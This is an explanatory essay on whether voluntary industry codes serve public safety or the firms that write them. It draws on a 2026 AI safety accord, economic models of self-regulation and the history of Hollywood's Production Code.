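# Do voluntary industry codes serve safety or the firms that write them?

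## What is a voluntary code, and how could one tell whom it serves?

A voluntary code is a set of rules of conduct that firms adopt, alone or through an association, without being legally required to. Industries tend to write such codes when the public becomes alarmed about what they do. Hollywood's studios wrote one in 1930, over the morals of their films, and American chemical companies did so in 1989, five years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Do these codes deliver the protection they promise, or do they chiefly serve the firms behind them, by holding off regulation, burdening rivals or limiting competition? AI has made this old question pressing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the accord), a one-page set of safety promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI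 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that it made industry self-regulation Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. In early December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, however, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

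### From one company's policy to a supervised regulator

An inventory by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2001) defined codes of conduct as "commitments voluntarily made by companies, associations or other entities" that set standards for doing business. A code binds only those who sign up to it. A company that belongs to the association or agreement behind a code is a member firm, and any other company in the industry is an outsider.

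The simplest code is one company's own policy. The clothing companies Gap and Levi's each wrote a code of conduct, which gave the textile mills supplying them a reason to show good environmental behaviour. An AI company's published safety framework is another example. In it, the company links what its models can do to the safeguards it promises, and the company alone writes, interprets and can change the framework.

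An association's code covers many firms at once. In 1991, for example, the National Association of Chemical Distributors adopted a code that requires members to stop selling to customers whose handling of chemicals conflicts with the code. Some associations make their code a condition of membership, so a firm can escape the rules only by giving up the lobbying and other services its dues pay for.

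The least voluntary arrangement is the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that sets and enforces rules for an industry, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. FINRA, the SRO for American brokerage firms, works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokers who deal with the public have to join. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled a standards body on FINRA and hope to launch it by early 2027, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that they now plan to do without government oversight.

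The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) places self-regulation and government regulation at opposite ends of a continuum, with "co-regulation", in which firms and officials share the work, in between. It also uses a finer classification from the scholars Bartle and Vass, under which the accord would probably count as "facilitated" self-regulation, meaning that the state openly supports the scheme but no statute backs it.

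### Motive, design and effect

A code can serve both safety and its members. A toymakers' code that keeps small detachable parts out of toys for toddlers protects children and also protects sales. A code can instead help only its members, if they promise what all of them already do and a legislature drops a bill in return. It can also fail everyone. *About voluntary industry codes of conduct*, advice from the Australian state agency Consumer Affairs Victoria, warns that a badly designed code misses its objectives and still burdens those who signed. The least likely outcome is a code that makes the public safer at a lasting loss to its members. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) argues that shareholders and cheaper competitors soon discipline managers who give profit away. Showing that a code was good for the industry therefore proves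 very little, since any code that lasts probably is.

It helps to separate three questions about a code: why firms adopted it (motive), what it requires and who enforces it (design), and what changed compared with having no code (effect).

The motives for adopting a code are often plain. An Australian government taskforce concluded, in the Australian Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation*, that industries regulate themselves when they have a reason to, such as a wish to raise consumer confidence or "head off" government regulation. The second motive, forestalling regulation, means adopting a code to make a law less likely or weaker. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, found environmental codes at only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, most of them in industries that the public distrusted, such as chemicals,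 oil and paper. She hypothesized that such codes work mainly to deflect regulation. But a self-interested motive does not determine a code's effect. Firms that want to avoid a law may find that causing less harm is the easiest convincing way to do it, and well-meaning firms can write a code too vague to change anything.

Design is easier to check, because anyone can read the rules. Nash compared how ambitious the codes' goals were and how firmly the codes tied members to particular actions. The codes differed little in ambition, since every one she compared had members take some responsibility for their products after sale. They differed a good deal in the actions they required. Textile manufacturers only had to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns, whereas chemical distributors had to cut off customers who broke the rules.

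Even a well-designed code can fail in practice. British payday lenders, who make small short-term loans at high interest, adopted industry standards in 2012. The government surveyed their customers in May and June 2013. According to the OECD, the survey showed that lenders were not fully following the standards and that the industry had failed to regulate itself effectively.

### Five tests

Motives are easy to hide and effects are hard to measure, so it helps to ask questions that can be answered from a code's record. Five such questions matter most here. A code can do well on some and badly on others, and no single answer is decisive.

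*Does the code require anything costly that firms would not have done anyway?* Firms don't need a code to make them do what is already profitable. Associations face strong pressure to weaken their codes, because they want every important company to join and the least willing one can hold out for weaker terms. The OECD lists this among the main hazards of self-regulation. A code's wording often shows how little it requires. Apart from clauses telling members to obey the law, the codes Nash studied set no standards of performance. A chemical company, for example, had to take measures "appropriate to the risk level" when distributing its products, but it decided for itself what was appropriate. A costly requirement doesn't prove that a code serves safety, since paperwork is costly too.

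*Are violators punished?* An association can publish a member's failure, fine it or expel it. It can also refer the case to a more powerful body. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory programme for American advertising, refers companies that ignore its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission. Without such a backstop, as Lenox points out, a member can escape a penalty by resigning. It may then free-ride, which means enjoying the shared benefit of a code, such as a better reputation for the industry, without complying with it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported.

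*Are members and outsiders treated alike?* If a code's purpose is safety, it should apply the same rule to the same hazard, whoever creates it. A code can instead favour outsiders, who avoid the expense of complying, or it can favour members. Established firms may back an accreditation scheme that newcomers cannot afford or pass. This is a case of raising rivals' costs, which means supporting a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself. The risk grows when a few companies control the body that writes the rules. It is related to regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Capture can happen to private regulators as well as public ones.

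*Does the code permit members to exceed it?* A safety code can set a floor or a ceiling. If lift manufacturers agree on a minimum strength for emergency brakes, any of them may still fit a stronger brake and advertise it. If they agree instead that none will offer a stronger brake than the others, they all save the cost of competing on safety, and buyers may never learn that a better brake was possible. Both agreements could have the same title and preamble. The accord terms reported in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* include no ceiling.

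*Does the code replace a stronger law or prepare one?* Some codes clearly prepare one. The American toy industry's association wrote a safety standard in 1976 that grew into a formal standard, which Congress endorsed and the Consumer Product Safety Commission had made mandatory by 2012. The wireless industry's code looks more like a replacement. In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large phone bill. The industry revised its code to provide free usage alerts, and the commission put its rule on hold. Even this case is not clear-cut, because the commission kept the right to act if companies broke their word, and the threat of regulation may have made the code work.

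The accord has not yet passed or failed this last test. Its text includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Basu reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the job as done once the accord was signed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Two months later Amodei argued that voluntary measures by individual companies were not enough and that only a law could secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Some states have already passed laws. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, notes that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026 and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. In California, a practice that began as voluntary is now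 a legal duty. Congress has not yet passed bipartisan bills that would require audits and incident reporting.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

The natural comparison, between members and outsiders, can mismeasure a code's effect because firms choose whether to join, and those that do already differ from the rest. This selection problem can bias the result in either direction. The code will look better than it is if careful firms join because compliance is easy for them, and worse if careless firms join because membership gives them cover. Lenox reports the second pattern in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, where dirtier companies were generally more likely to join, although some large, cleaner ones did too.

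Whether a code appears to work can depend on which comparison one makes. Suppose that the average member had 12 accidents a year before the code and 9 five years later, while the average outsider went from 6 to 4. Members still have more than twice as many accidents as outsiders, so the code looks harmful. But members cut their accidents by 3 and outsiders by only 2, so it looks helpful. In proportion, members improved by 25 per cent and outsiders by 33 per cent, so it looks useless. To judge the code's effect, one would need to know how many accidents members would have had without it, and none of these comparisons shows that.

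Studying the same firms before and after they join a code avoids comparing unlike companies, but codes tend to appear when laws and public pressure are also changing. Nash describes this happening in American forestry. In 1990 the government listed the northern spotted owl as a threatened species, which ended logging on about 9 million acres. Clean air and water laws were forcing paper mills to install new equipment, and most people polled thought the industry did not practise sustainable forestry. The industry's association launched its forestry code in 1994. If the forests did better afterwards, the code was one of several possible explanations.

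Outsiders are also an imperfect comparison group, because they face the same threat of a new law and may copy members' safer methods. A study can then miss a real benefit.

A code's effect on safety is harder to judge when the code forestalls regulation. Without the code, a statute might have passed, so the code could have made the public safer than no rules would have, but less safe than the statute would have. Comparing members with non-members cannot detect this loss, because the statute would have bound both.

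For these reasons, descriptions of codes by the people who run them deserve limited weight. The OECD drew its list of benefits from 23 cases, using material from governments, businesses and civil society. It acknowledges that hardly any of the cases had been independently evaluated and that the collection leaves out areas where self-regulation did not work. Better evidence requires figures from outside the industry, records from before the code began, and a comparison with similar firms that did not join. Researchers could find something close to that in the chemical industry. They could not compare members with nonmembers in American nuclear power, because every plant operator belongs to the industry's safety institute.

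### The limits that antitrust law sets

A code that several companies share is an agreement between competitors, which American courts treat with suspicion under antitrust law. Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890 declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would forbid many ordinary business contracts, so the courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018) sets out two ways for a restraint to be unreasonable. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, are illegal whatever their purpose or effect. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition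 in some market, which usually means examining how much power the firms have there. The firms may then answer that the agreement helps competition, for instance by making products easier to compare. If they do, the challenger can still win by showing that they could have achieved the same benefit with less restraint. A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 1*. Section 1 does not cover a company that writes a safety policy entirely on its own, because it has made no agreement, but an association that fines its members or organises a boycott of outsiders may fall under it. Australia's competition regulator can authorise certain anti-competitive conduct in advance if the public benefits, as the ACCC's *Voluntary codes* explains. Section 1 has no such procedure.

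## Why would competing firms agree to bind themselves?

A firm that signs a code takes on costs that its competitors may avoid, and signing jointly with them also carries some antitrust risk. Economists have offered several explanations for why firms sign anyway. In some, customers or the public benefit along with the firms, and in others the firms gain at someone else's expense. Several explanations can apply to the same code because its members may have different motives.

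### A reputation that firms share

Union Carbide owned the plant that leaked at Bhopal, but the shares of other chemical companies fell too. Lenox explains this with the idea of a reputation commons, which he developed with Andrew King and Michael Barnett. An industry's good name is like a common pasture that every firm uses and any firm can spoil.

The argument is that neighbours, customers and campaigners would like to punish dirty firms and reward clean ones, but seldom have reliable figures for telling them apart. They therefore blame the whole industry, or pick on a company because it is large and well known. A clean firm can publish its own record, but nobody can judge that record without similar figures from its competitors, and it may only give campaigners more to criticise. Making its own plants safer doesn't protect the firm either, since it may be blamed for an accident at a competitor's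 plant. It needs its competitors to improve too, and a code is one way to get them to.

If this account is right, codes should appear where the public can't tell one firm from another, often after one firm's accident has hurt the rest. The firms with the most to lose should lead, as large companies such as Dow and DuPont did in chemicals. If so, a government could also reduce the need for a code by publishing figures on each plant, as the United States does for toxic emissions, because people could then hold the firm that pollutes responsible instead of its whole industry.

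But a firm can improve its reputation by joining without improving its conduct. Membership can protect even a careless firm, for example as evidence in court that it followed accepted industry practice. That protection attracts careless firms (adverse selection) and gives every member less reason to spend money on safety (moral hazard). Lenox concludes that an association must check on its members and expel those that fail, or the code will attract the firms it was meant to reform.

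### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Customers, too, may be unable to judge what they are buying. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how this can drive good products out of a market. Suppose that half the makers of some machine build it safely, at a cost of 80, and half build it unsafely, at a cost of 30. Buyers would pay 100 for a safe machine and 40 for an unsafe one. They can't tell which is which, so they offer no more than the average, 70. The safe makers can't cover their costs and leave. Buyers realise that only unsafe machines remain and offer at most 40. Nobody sells safe machines any more, even though buyers would pay 100 for one and it costs only 80 to make.

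A code can repair such a market if it lets buyers recognise safe machines or keeps unsafe ones out. Akerlof counted guarantees, brand names and professional licences among the institutions that do this. Makers of safe machines could then charge up to 100, so they have an honest commercial reason to want a strict code, and their customers can gain from it too.

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, studied minimum quality standards as a remedy and found that they make society better off in a number of cases, but that a profession or industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. A standard raises the average quality of what is on sale but also reduces the number of sellers. Those who remain can charge more, so they gain from raising the standard even after the extra quality has stopped being worth its price to buyers. Metzger, in a later working paper for the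 Federal Trade Commission, agreed that markets with poorly informed buyers generally suffer from Akerlof's problem, but found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, so the problem alone doesn't justify one.

This account covers people who both buy the product and bear the consequences. Most neighbours of a chemical plant are not its customers, so it cannot charge them more for safety. We would therefore expect codes of this type to deal well with dangers that buyers fear for themselves and poorly with harm to bystanders.

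### Holding off a law

Firms that expect a law may prefer to do something smaller first. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this as a game. Firms decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily, then consumers decide whether to spend money and effort organising to press for a law. If they do, both sides lobby over how strict it will be. Firms may find it cheapest to cut pollution just enough that consumers no longer think the fight worthwhile. In American data, the economists found that firms reduced toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which they took as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation.

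A small example shows why such a code is attractive but hard to sustain. Ten identical firms face a proposed law that would cost each of them 10. Without a code, the law has a 0.6 probability of passing, so each firm expects to lose 6. If all ten join a code that costs each firm 3, the probability falls to 0.2 and the expected loss from the law falls to 2. Each firm then spends 3 to reduce its expected loss by 4, a net gain of 1.

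A single firm that stays out saves 3. If each member lowers the probability by 0.04, the firm's absence raises it only from 0.2 to 0.24, which costs the firm an expected 0.4. Free-riding therefore leaves it 2.6 better off, while the other nine pay for the code and bear the same extra risk. The firm does better by staying out whatever the others do, since joining always costs it 3 and saves it 0.4. If every firm reasons this way, there is no code and each expects to lose 6 instead of 5. Models of races between AI companies centre on a similar conflict, in which a company that skips precautions gains ground on those that take them.

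Codes do exist, so something must overcome this temptation. A penalty larger than 2.6 would be enough, provided that a firm could not escape it by resigning. Lenox cites the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, who ostracised merchants for breaking their commercial code. But modern competitors risk an antitrust case if they organise a boycott.

A larger firm also has more to gain from joining. If the law would cost one firm 80 instead of 10, its own membership saves it 3.2, more than the 3 it pays, even if nobody else joins. This fits Lenox's observation that the largest chemical companies kept their industry's code going while smaller firms stayed out.

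Even identical firms may stay in a code if each thinks that leaving would end it. In the example, eight members lower the probability by 0.32, which is worth 3.2 to each of them, slightly more than the code costs. Seven members lower it by only 0.28, worth 2.8 to each, so they would do better without a code. If eight firms have joined and each believes the rest would give up if it left, all eight stay and the remaining two free-ride. Segerson and Dawson, whose work Lenox cites, showed that fear of such a collapse can keep some firms in.

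### What the public gets from the bargain

So far the example has counted only the firms' costs. Suppose the law would avert harm worth 30 per firm, the code would avert harm worth 5, and the law would replace the code if it passed. Without the code, the law has a 0.6 chance of passing, so the expected harm averted is 0.6 × 30 = 18 per firm. With the code, that chance falls to 0.2, and the expected harm averted is (0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 5) = 10. Each firm gains 1 and the public loses 8 per firm, even though the members could truthfully announce that their code had reduced harm. The public breaks even only if the code averts 15, half as much as the law would.

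Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett derived conditions under which a code that forestalls a law leaves both firms and consumers better off. Van Koten (2021), in *Self-regulation and governmental oversight*, attributes the gain to avoiding a costly contest for influence between industry and consumers.

The results differ because the ten-firm example lets the probability of a law fall to 0.2 however little the code achieves. In the model of Maxwell and his colleagues, consumers decide whether to seek the law, knowing what the firms have already done. The example can include this choice by assuming that the law has no chance unless the public campaigns for it, that a campaign gives it a probability of 0.6, and that campaigning costs the public 12 per firm. With no code, the public campaigns and expects 18 − 12 = 6. With the code that averts 5, it can accept those 5 or campaign anyway. Campaigning brings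 18 from the law, plus 0.4 × 5 = 2 from the code in case the law fails, minus 12, which makes 8. Since 8 is more than 5, the weak code does not stop the public from campaigning.

To stop the campaign, the firms have to offer a code that averts harm of at least 10. The public then accepts it and ends up with 10 instead of 6. The code averts less harm than the 18 expected from the law, but the public saves more than the difference by not campaigning. If campaigning cost only 3, the code would have to avert 25, nearly as much as the law.

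Whether the public benefits when a code forestalls a law therefore depends on who can end the push for the law and what they know. People who can see what a code achieves, and can still press for the law, will accept the code only if it gives them at least as much as they expect to gain by continuing the fight. The public can lose badly if legislators move on as soon as an industry announces a code, or if nobody can check what was announced.

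### Burdening rivals

Sometimes firms welcome a costly rule because it costs their competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with a price war. A large firm that sells below cost to drive out a smaller one loses money immediately and can only hope to recover it later. If it raises the smaller firm's costs instead, that firm quickly produces less. The large firm can then raise its price or take over some of the sales without waiting for the smaller firm to close, so it profits even if its rival survives.

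Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Suppose a safety rule adds 1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and 5 to each small firm's. The small firms cut production, and the market price rises by, say, 3. The dominant firm now earns 2 more on every unit it sells. In general, the dominant firm gains if the rule raises the price at which it can sell its existing output by more than it raises its average cost. The strategy works best when buyers have no good substitute. If they would switch to another product at the first increase, the price can't rise and the firm gains nothing.

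Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A yearly audit that costs 1 million adds 0.10 per unit for a company selling 10 million units and 10 per unit for one selling 100,000. The small company may close, or never enter the market. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it. They also showed that, where newcomers can't enter, a cost that falls on every firm can raise the whole industry's profits, because the price may go up by more than the average cost does. So a code's expense is poor evidence that its members are making a sacrifice.

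A voluntary code doesn't raise the costs of a rival that ignores it. Members who want to raise outsiders' costs need someone to impose the code, such as the government or large customers who buy only from certified firms. We should therefore expect firms with this motive to ask for their code to become law, and firms that adopted a code to forestall regulation to resist a law.

Even when firms ask for a law, their motive can be unclear. In the ten-firm example, the eight members might want a law to make the other two share the burden, without wishing to drive anyone out. Lenox points out that lobbying for a mandatory standard is one way to end free-riding but also creates barriers to entry. The details of the proposed rule are better evidence of motive than the request. A requirement that is expensive for small firms and does little about the risks they create looks like an attempt to harm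 them.

### Moral campaigners and firms that profit

Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, came to a similar suspicion after joining the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, in 1976. He reviewed proposed regulations there and hoped to get rid of wasteful ones, but found that some people in the regulated industries feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. His explanation takes its name from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day.

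This account adds a reason why a rule that serves a narrow interest can win in public. Yandle returned to the subject in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that neither moral appeals nor campaign money could get such a rule passed alone. Campaigners give politicians an argument they can use openly, and firms help pay for the politics. The campaigners also monitor the rule's enforcement, so the firms don't have to.

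The two groups want different things, and a rule's details can reflect the difference. Bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking would ruin them. In 1977 Congress required all new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because a power station that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. Yandle lists several signs of such an alliance, including rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, exemptions for existing plants, and stricter limits for new ones.

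Yandle wrote about laws, but campaigners and firms can jointly support a voluntary code in the same way. His account fits almost anything, though, because nearly every rule benefits some firm. Yandle himself remarked that anyone who knows the theory finds bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. A firm's profit also doesn't show that a rule has failed. Logging restrictions protected the northern spotted owl's forest, but they also drove up the price of timber, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81 per cent more than a year earlier.

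### Why a self-regulator may not look hard for violations

Once firms have signed a code, its effect depends on how closely someone checks that they follow it. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, showed that a self-regulatory organisation working for its members has a reason to check less than their customers would want, even if no one in the organisation is corrupt.

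Their model concerns brokers who invest other people's money. The broker knows how an investment turned out, and the customer doesn't. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, tested the model in a laboratory with investments that returned either 200 or 20. A broker who receives 200 can report 20 and keep the other 180. Customers can rely on investigations and penalties to prevent this, or they can promise a success fee large enough to make honesty pay. With no investigations, the fee has to be 180. If the SRO investigates a third of all low reports and takes everything from the liars it catches, lying brings a broker only 120 on average, so a fee of 120 is enough. If it investigates two thirds, a fee of 60 is enough. (Brokers who dislike risk, as those in the original model do, would accept somewhat less.)

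More investigation thus lowers the income of every broker, including the honest ones. An SRO that wants its members to prosper will investigate rarely, and customers will have to pay high fees to keep brokers honest. The main restraint on it is that customers with good alternatives will take their money elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), shows that if brokers don't mind risk, controlling enforcement is worth as much to them as acting together as a monopoly.

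This can be consistent with Leland's expectation that an industry's standards would be too strict, because the same organisation can set demanding entry requirements and police its members lightly. Existing members benefit from both, since the entry requirements keep competitors out and the light policing keeps up members' income.

Government oversight changes how often it is best for the SRO to investigate brokers. In the model, the government can also investigate them, though at a higher cost because it has less information. It observes how often the SRO investigates, then adds as many investigations as it thinks are missing. Customers pay for all the investigations, and the expense drives some of them away, which hurts the brokers too. The SRO does best by investigating exactly as often as the government would have by itself, because the government then adds no investigations.

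The payoffs in Van Koten and Ortmann's main experiment show how the threat of government investigation can make a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) stricter. An SRO left alone investigates 32 per cent of low reports, which earns its members 17 and leaves customers 7. If the government is watching, the same policy earns members only 10, because the government adds its own investigations. The SRO can earn them 11 by investigating 67 per cent, which is enough to keep the government from investigating. This raises the customers' payoff from 7 to 13.

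The researchers had 168 people in Prague play versions of this game in pairs. In the last rounds, 50 to 60 per cent of the pairs made the choices that the theory predicts, compared with the 11 per cent expected by chance. Players in the government's role nearly always responded in their own best interest, while those in the SRO's role found it harder to anticipate that response. The experiment supports the strategic reasoning, but it can't show that real SROs face such payoffs, because the researchers gave the players the payoffs.

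The good outcome also requires the government to know how much the SRO actually investigates. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, considered an SRO that can announce one policy and carry out another. With the payoffs above, it would like to announce a 67 per cent investigation rate, carry out only 32 per cent, and collect 17 for its members. A government that foresees this will ignore the announcement and investigate for itself, which leaves the SRO no reason to investigate. Members then get 8 and customers 6, both less than when the SRO was bound by its word. Van Koten's fairly light remedy is for the government to verify that the SRO does what it announced and penalise it if it doesn't.

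Self-policing can also weaken other forms of discipline. Customers who distrust a broker's results can stop using that broker. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that investigations by a self-regulatory organisation, which penalise only proven fraud, can displace this reputational penalty. Members can then gain at their customers' expense.

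In these models, customers can leave. People living near a dangerous plant usually can't leave easily, and the plant's owner loses no sales if they do. An SRO that polices risks to bystanders therefore lacks one of the restraints in the models, so the threat of government action matters more.

### Telling the accounts apart

A disaster damages an industry's reputation and also prompts legislators to draft bills, so a code that follows one fits both the reputation account and the forestalling account. The two accounts can be told apart if the bills fail while the public is still angry, because firms that care about their reputation should then keep the code strong, while firms that only feared the law should let it weaken.

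| Account | What one would observe if it were true |
|---|---|
| Protecting a shared reputation | One firm's accident hurts the others, and a code follows. The most exposed firms lead it and press careless ones to improve. |
| Informing buyers | Members advertise that they comply, and can charge more for it. The rules cover dangers to buyers better than dangers to bystanders. |
| Forestalling regulation | The code appears when a law looks likely, members cite it as a reason not to legislate, and it weakens once the threat has passed. |
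| Raising rivals' costs | Members want the code imposed on outsiders. It costs small or new firms more than the risks they create would justify. |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | Campaigners argue for the rule in public while firms shape its details. It prescribes a technology or spares existing producers. |
| Lax self-enforcement | Strict written rules go with few investigations and small penalties. Policing increases when the government can see it and threatens to step in. |

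## What did Hollywood's Production Code do for the studios?

Hollywood's film studios adopted the Production Code, a set of moral rules for their films, in 1930 and kept it in some form until 1968. The Code promised moral rather than physical protection, forbidding films to make crime or adultery attractive, especially to children. Nobody could measure how much harm it prevented, because it was unclear how much harm films did. Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office* recounts that the Payne Fund studies, a five-year research programme on films and the young, found that films could stir emotions and influence attitudes but mainly reinforced values that audiences already held. It is easier to trace what the Code did for the studios, because its administrators' letters survive and the federal government investigated the industry while the Code was in force.

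### Censors, voters and a trade association

Chicago began censoring films in 1907, and other cities and several states followed. Censorship boards could cut or ban films that studios had already paid to make, and different boards objected to different things. The Mutual Film Corporation, a distributor, challenged Ohio's censorship law, arguing first that it burdened trade between states and then that it violated freedom of speech. In *Mutual v. Ohio* (1915), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that films were "a business pure and simple" and, like circuses and other shows, capable of evil, so states could police them. In *Show Stoppers*, a history of film censorship as a business problem, Koppes traces the industry's later strategy to this defeat. Because studios couldn't get rid of censors in court, they had to keep voters and legislators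 from creating more.

In 1922 the largest companies formed a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, and hired Will Hays, then Postmaster General and chairman of the Republican National Committee, to run it. Scandals involving film stars had strengthened the campaign for censorship, but Maltby argues that the association worried more about antitrust law, because a few companies were taking control of the business, from making films to showing them.

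Hays's first big test came that year in Massachusetts, where voters decided whether to create a state censorship board. The association spent an estimated $150,000 on the campaign, Koppes reports, and the proposal lost by 563,173 votes to 208,252. State censorship spread no further, though Hays never managed to abolish the existing boards. Only seven of the 48 states had one, but together with the city boards they covered more than 60 per cent of domestic film sales. The Production Code came eight years after the Massachusetts vote, so it can't explain the victory there.

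In 1927 the association issued a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", compiled from what state and foreign censors were already cutting. Jason Joy, who administered it, could only advise studios. His best argument was that they wasted money by filming scenes they could not show. A careful studio would therefore have followed most of the list out of self-interest.

### A code that its members could evade

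Sound made censorship more expensive, because with early sound equipment any cut threw the speech out of step with the picture. A censor could cut a scene from a silent film without much damage. The studios also faced opposition from small theatre owners, who resented block booking, the practice of renting out films in large packages, often before making them. When neighbours complained about a film, these owners replied that the package left them no choice. Their association called for federal regulation of the industry, and the Protestant press joined in.

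Martin Quigley, a Catholic who published a film trade paper, proposed a code built on moral principles and recruited a Jesuit priest, Daniel Lord, to draft it. The producer Irving Thalberg wrote a rival draft on the premise that films only entertain and that people overrate their moral influence. The association published the Code on 31 March 1930. It combined Lord's general principles, including one that no film should lower its audience's moral standards, with a more detailed version of the 1927 list of prohibitions.

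The Code's enforcement was much weaker than its principles. Studios did not have to submit scripts, and a jury of production heads from the member firms settled disputes over finished films. Koppes writes that the jury usually sided with the studio that appealed, because each juror knew he might need the others' votes next time. By October 1930 Warner Bros. was sending in neither scripts nor films. The association made submitting both compulsory in September 1931 and banned new gangster films, but studios that could no longer make money from crime turned to films about sex.

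The studios were desperate for money. Weekly attendance fell from an estimated 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933. A daring film could fill a studio's best theatres immediately, while the public anger it caused fell on every studio. Koppes compares the industry to a cartel in which each member gains by undercutting the rest, except that the studios did it with racier films instead of lower prices. This is the free-riding problem of the ten-firm example, and for a time the Code failed to prevent it. In September 1932 Joy counted 24 films about illicit sex among the most prominent of the 111 then in production. The film executive Joseph Schenck told Hays that producers would abandon the Code if he made them live up to it, even if every state then set up a censor.

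Maltby argues that films, with occasional exceptions, became milder between 1930 and 1934, but that the public's standards tightened faster. He warns against picturing these years as a time without moral restraint. If he is right, the early Code had more effect than its reputation suggests.

### A boycott planned partly from inside

By the end of 1932 nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for federal regulation of the industry. Hays used this threat to put pressure on his own members. On 5 March 1933, with most of the big companies losing money and a new president about to reshape economic policy, he called an emergency meeting of the association's board. He argued that if people came to believe films did harm, the industry would have no defence against higher taxes or federal control. The board promised stricter enforcement, and letters to the studios began to order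 cuts rather than recommend them.

Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicist on Hays's staff, thought that producers would give way only to outside pressure. While the association was paying him, he and Quigley helped to plan a Catholic campaign against its members. In April 1934 the bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose supporters pledged to stay away from indecent films. The only sizeable boycott was in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros., the last studio to resist Breen, owned many theatres. Maltby cites reports that the boycott cut receipts by 40 per cent. Koppes puts the loss at 15 to 20 per cent in neighbourhood theatres, where the boycott worked best, and says independents owned most of those theatres.

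On 13 June 1934 the association's board created the Production Code Administration (PCA), put Breen in charge and abolished the producers' jury. Member firms agreed not to release any film without the PCA's certificate, known as the seal. At the bishops' request, the board later added a $25,000 fine for violations.

Maltby concludes that Hays used the campaign to get powers over his members that he had long wanted, though many histories describe the outcome as a surrender to the Church. The campaign's planners had steered the bishops away from linking their demands to block booking, which mattered far more to the studios' income than a few censored scenes. Lord himself came to feel that Quigley and Breen had sold the Legion out to the producers. The industry's publicity then exaggerated how bad things had been before July 1934, so that the PCA would look like a complete reform and groups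 still asking for federal regulation would lose support.

### How the seal worked

Breen's staff at the PCA followed a film from script to finished print. When a studio sent in a script, the PCA had 72 hours to comment. It had no formal power to forbid a script, but Breen could warn that he would reject any film made from it. The two sides then bargained, and writers often left in lines they expected to lose so that they could trade them for others. When the film was finished, the PCA viewed it and granted or refused the seal. A studio that disagreed could appeal only to the association's board in New York. The company heads there cared less about a producer's artistic hopes, and appeals rarely succeeded.

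The changes could affect a story's central plot. In Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, the hero gets away with murder. The PCA fought the independent producer David O. Selznick over this for a year, according to *The Motion Picture Industry in 1940-1941*. In his film, the death is an accident. Selznick called the Code "insane and inane and outmoded", and was so angry that he tried to organise other producers against it.

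In *The Motion Picture Industry*, a study for the Temporary National Economic Committee, the federal investigation of concentrated economic power, Bertrand, Evans and Blanchard (1941) give the best contemporary account of why the seal was so hard to refuse. They thought the fine made the Code enforceable. Maltby calls it window dressing because the association never tried to collect it, and doing so would probably have broken antitrust law.

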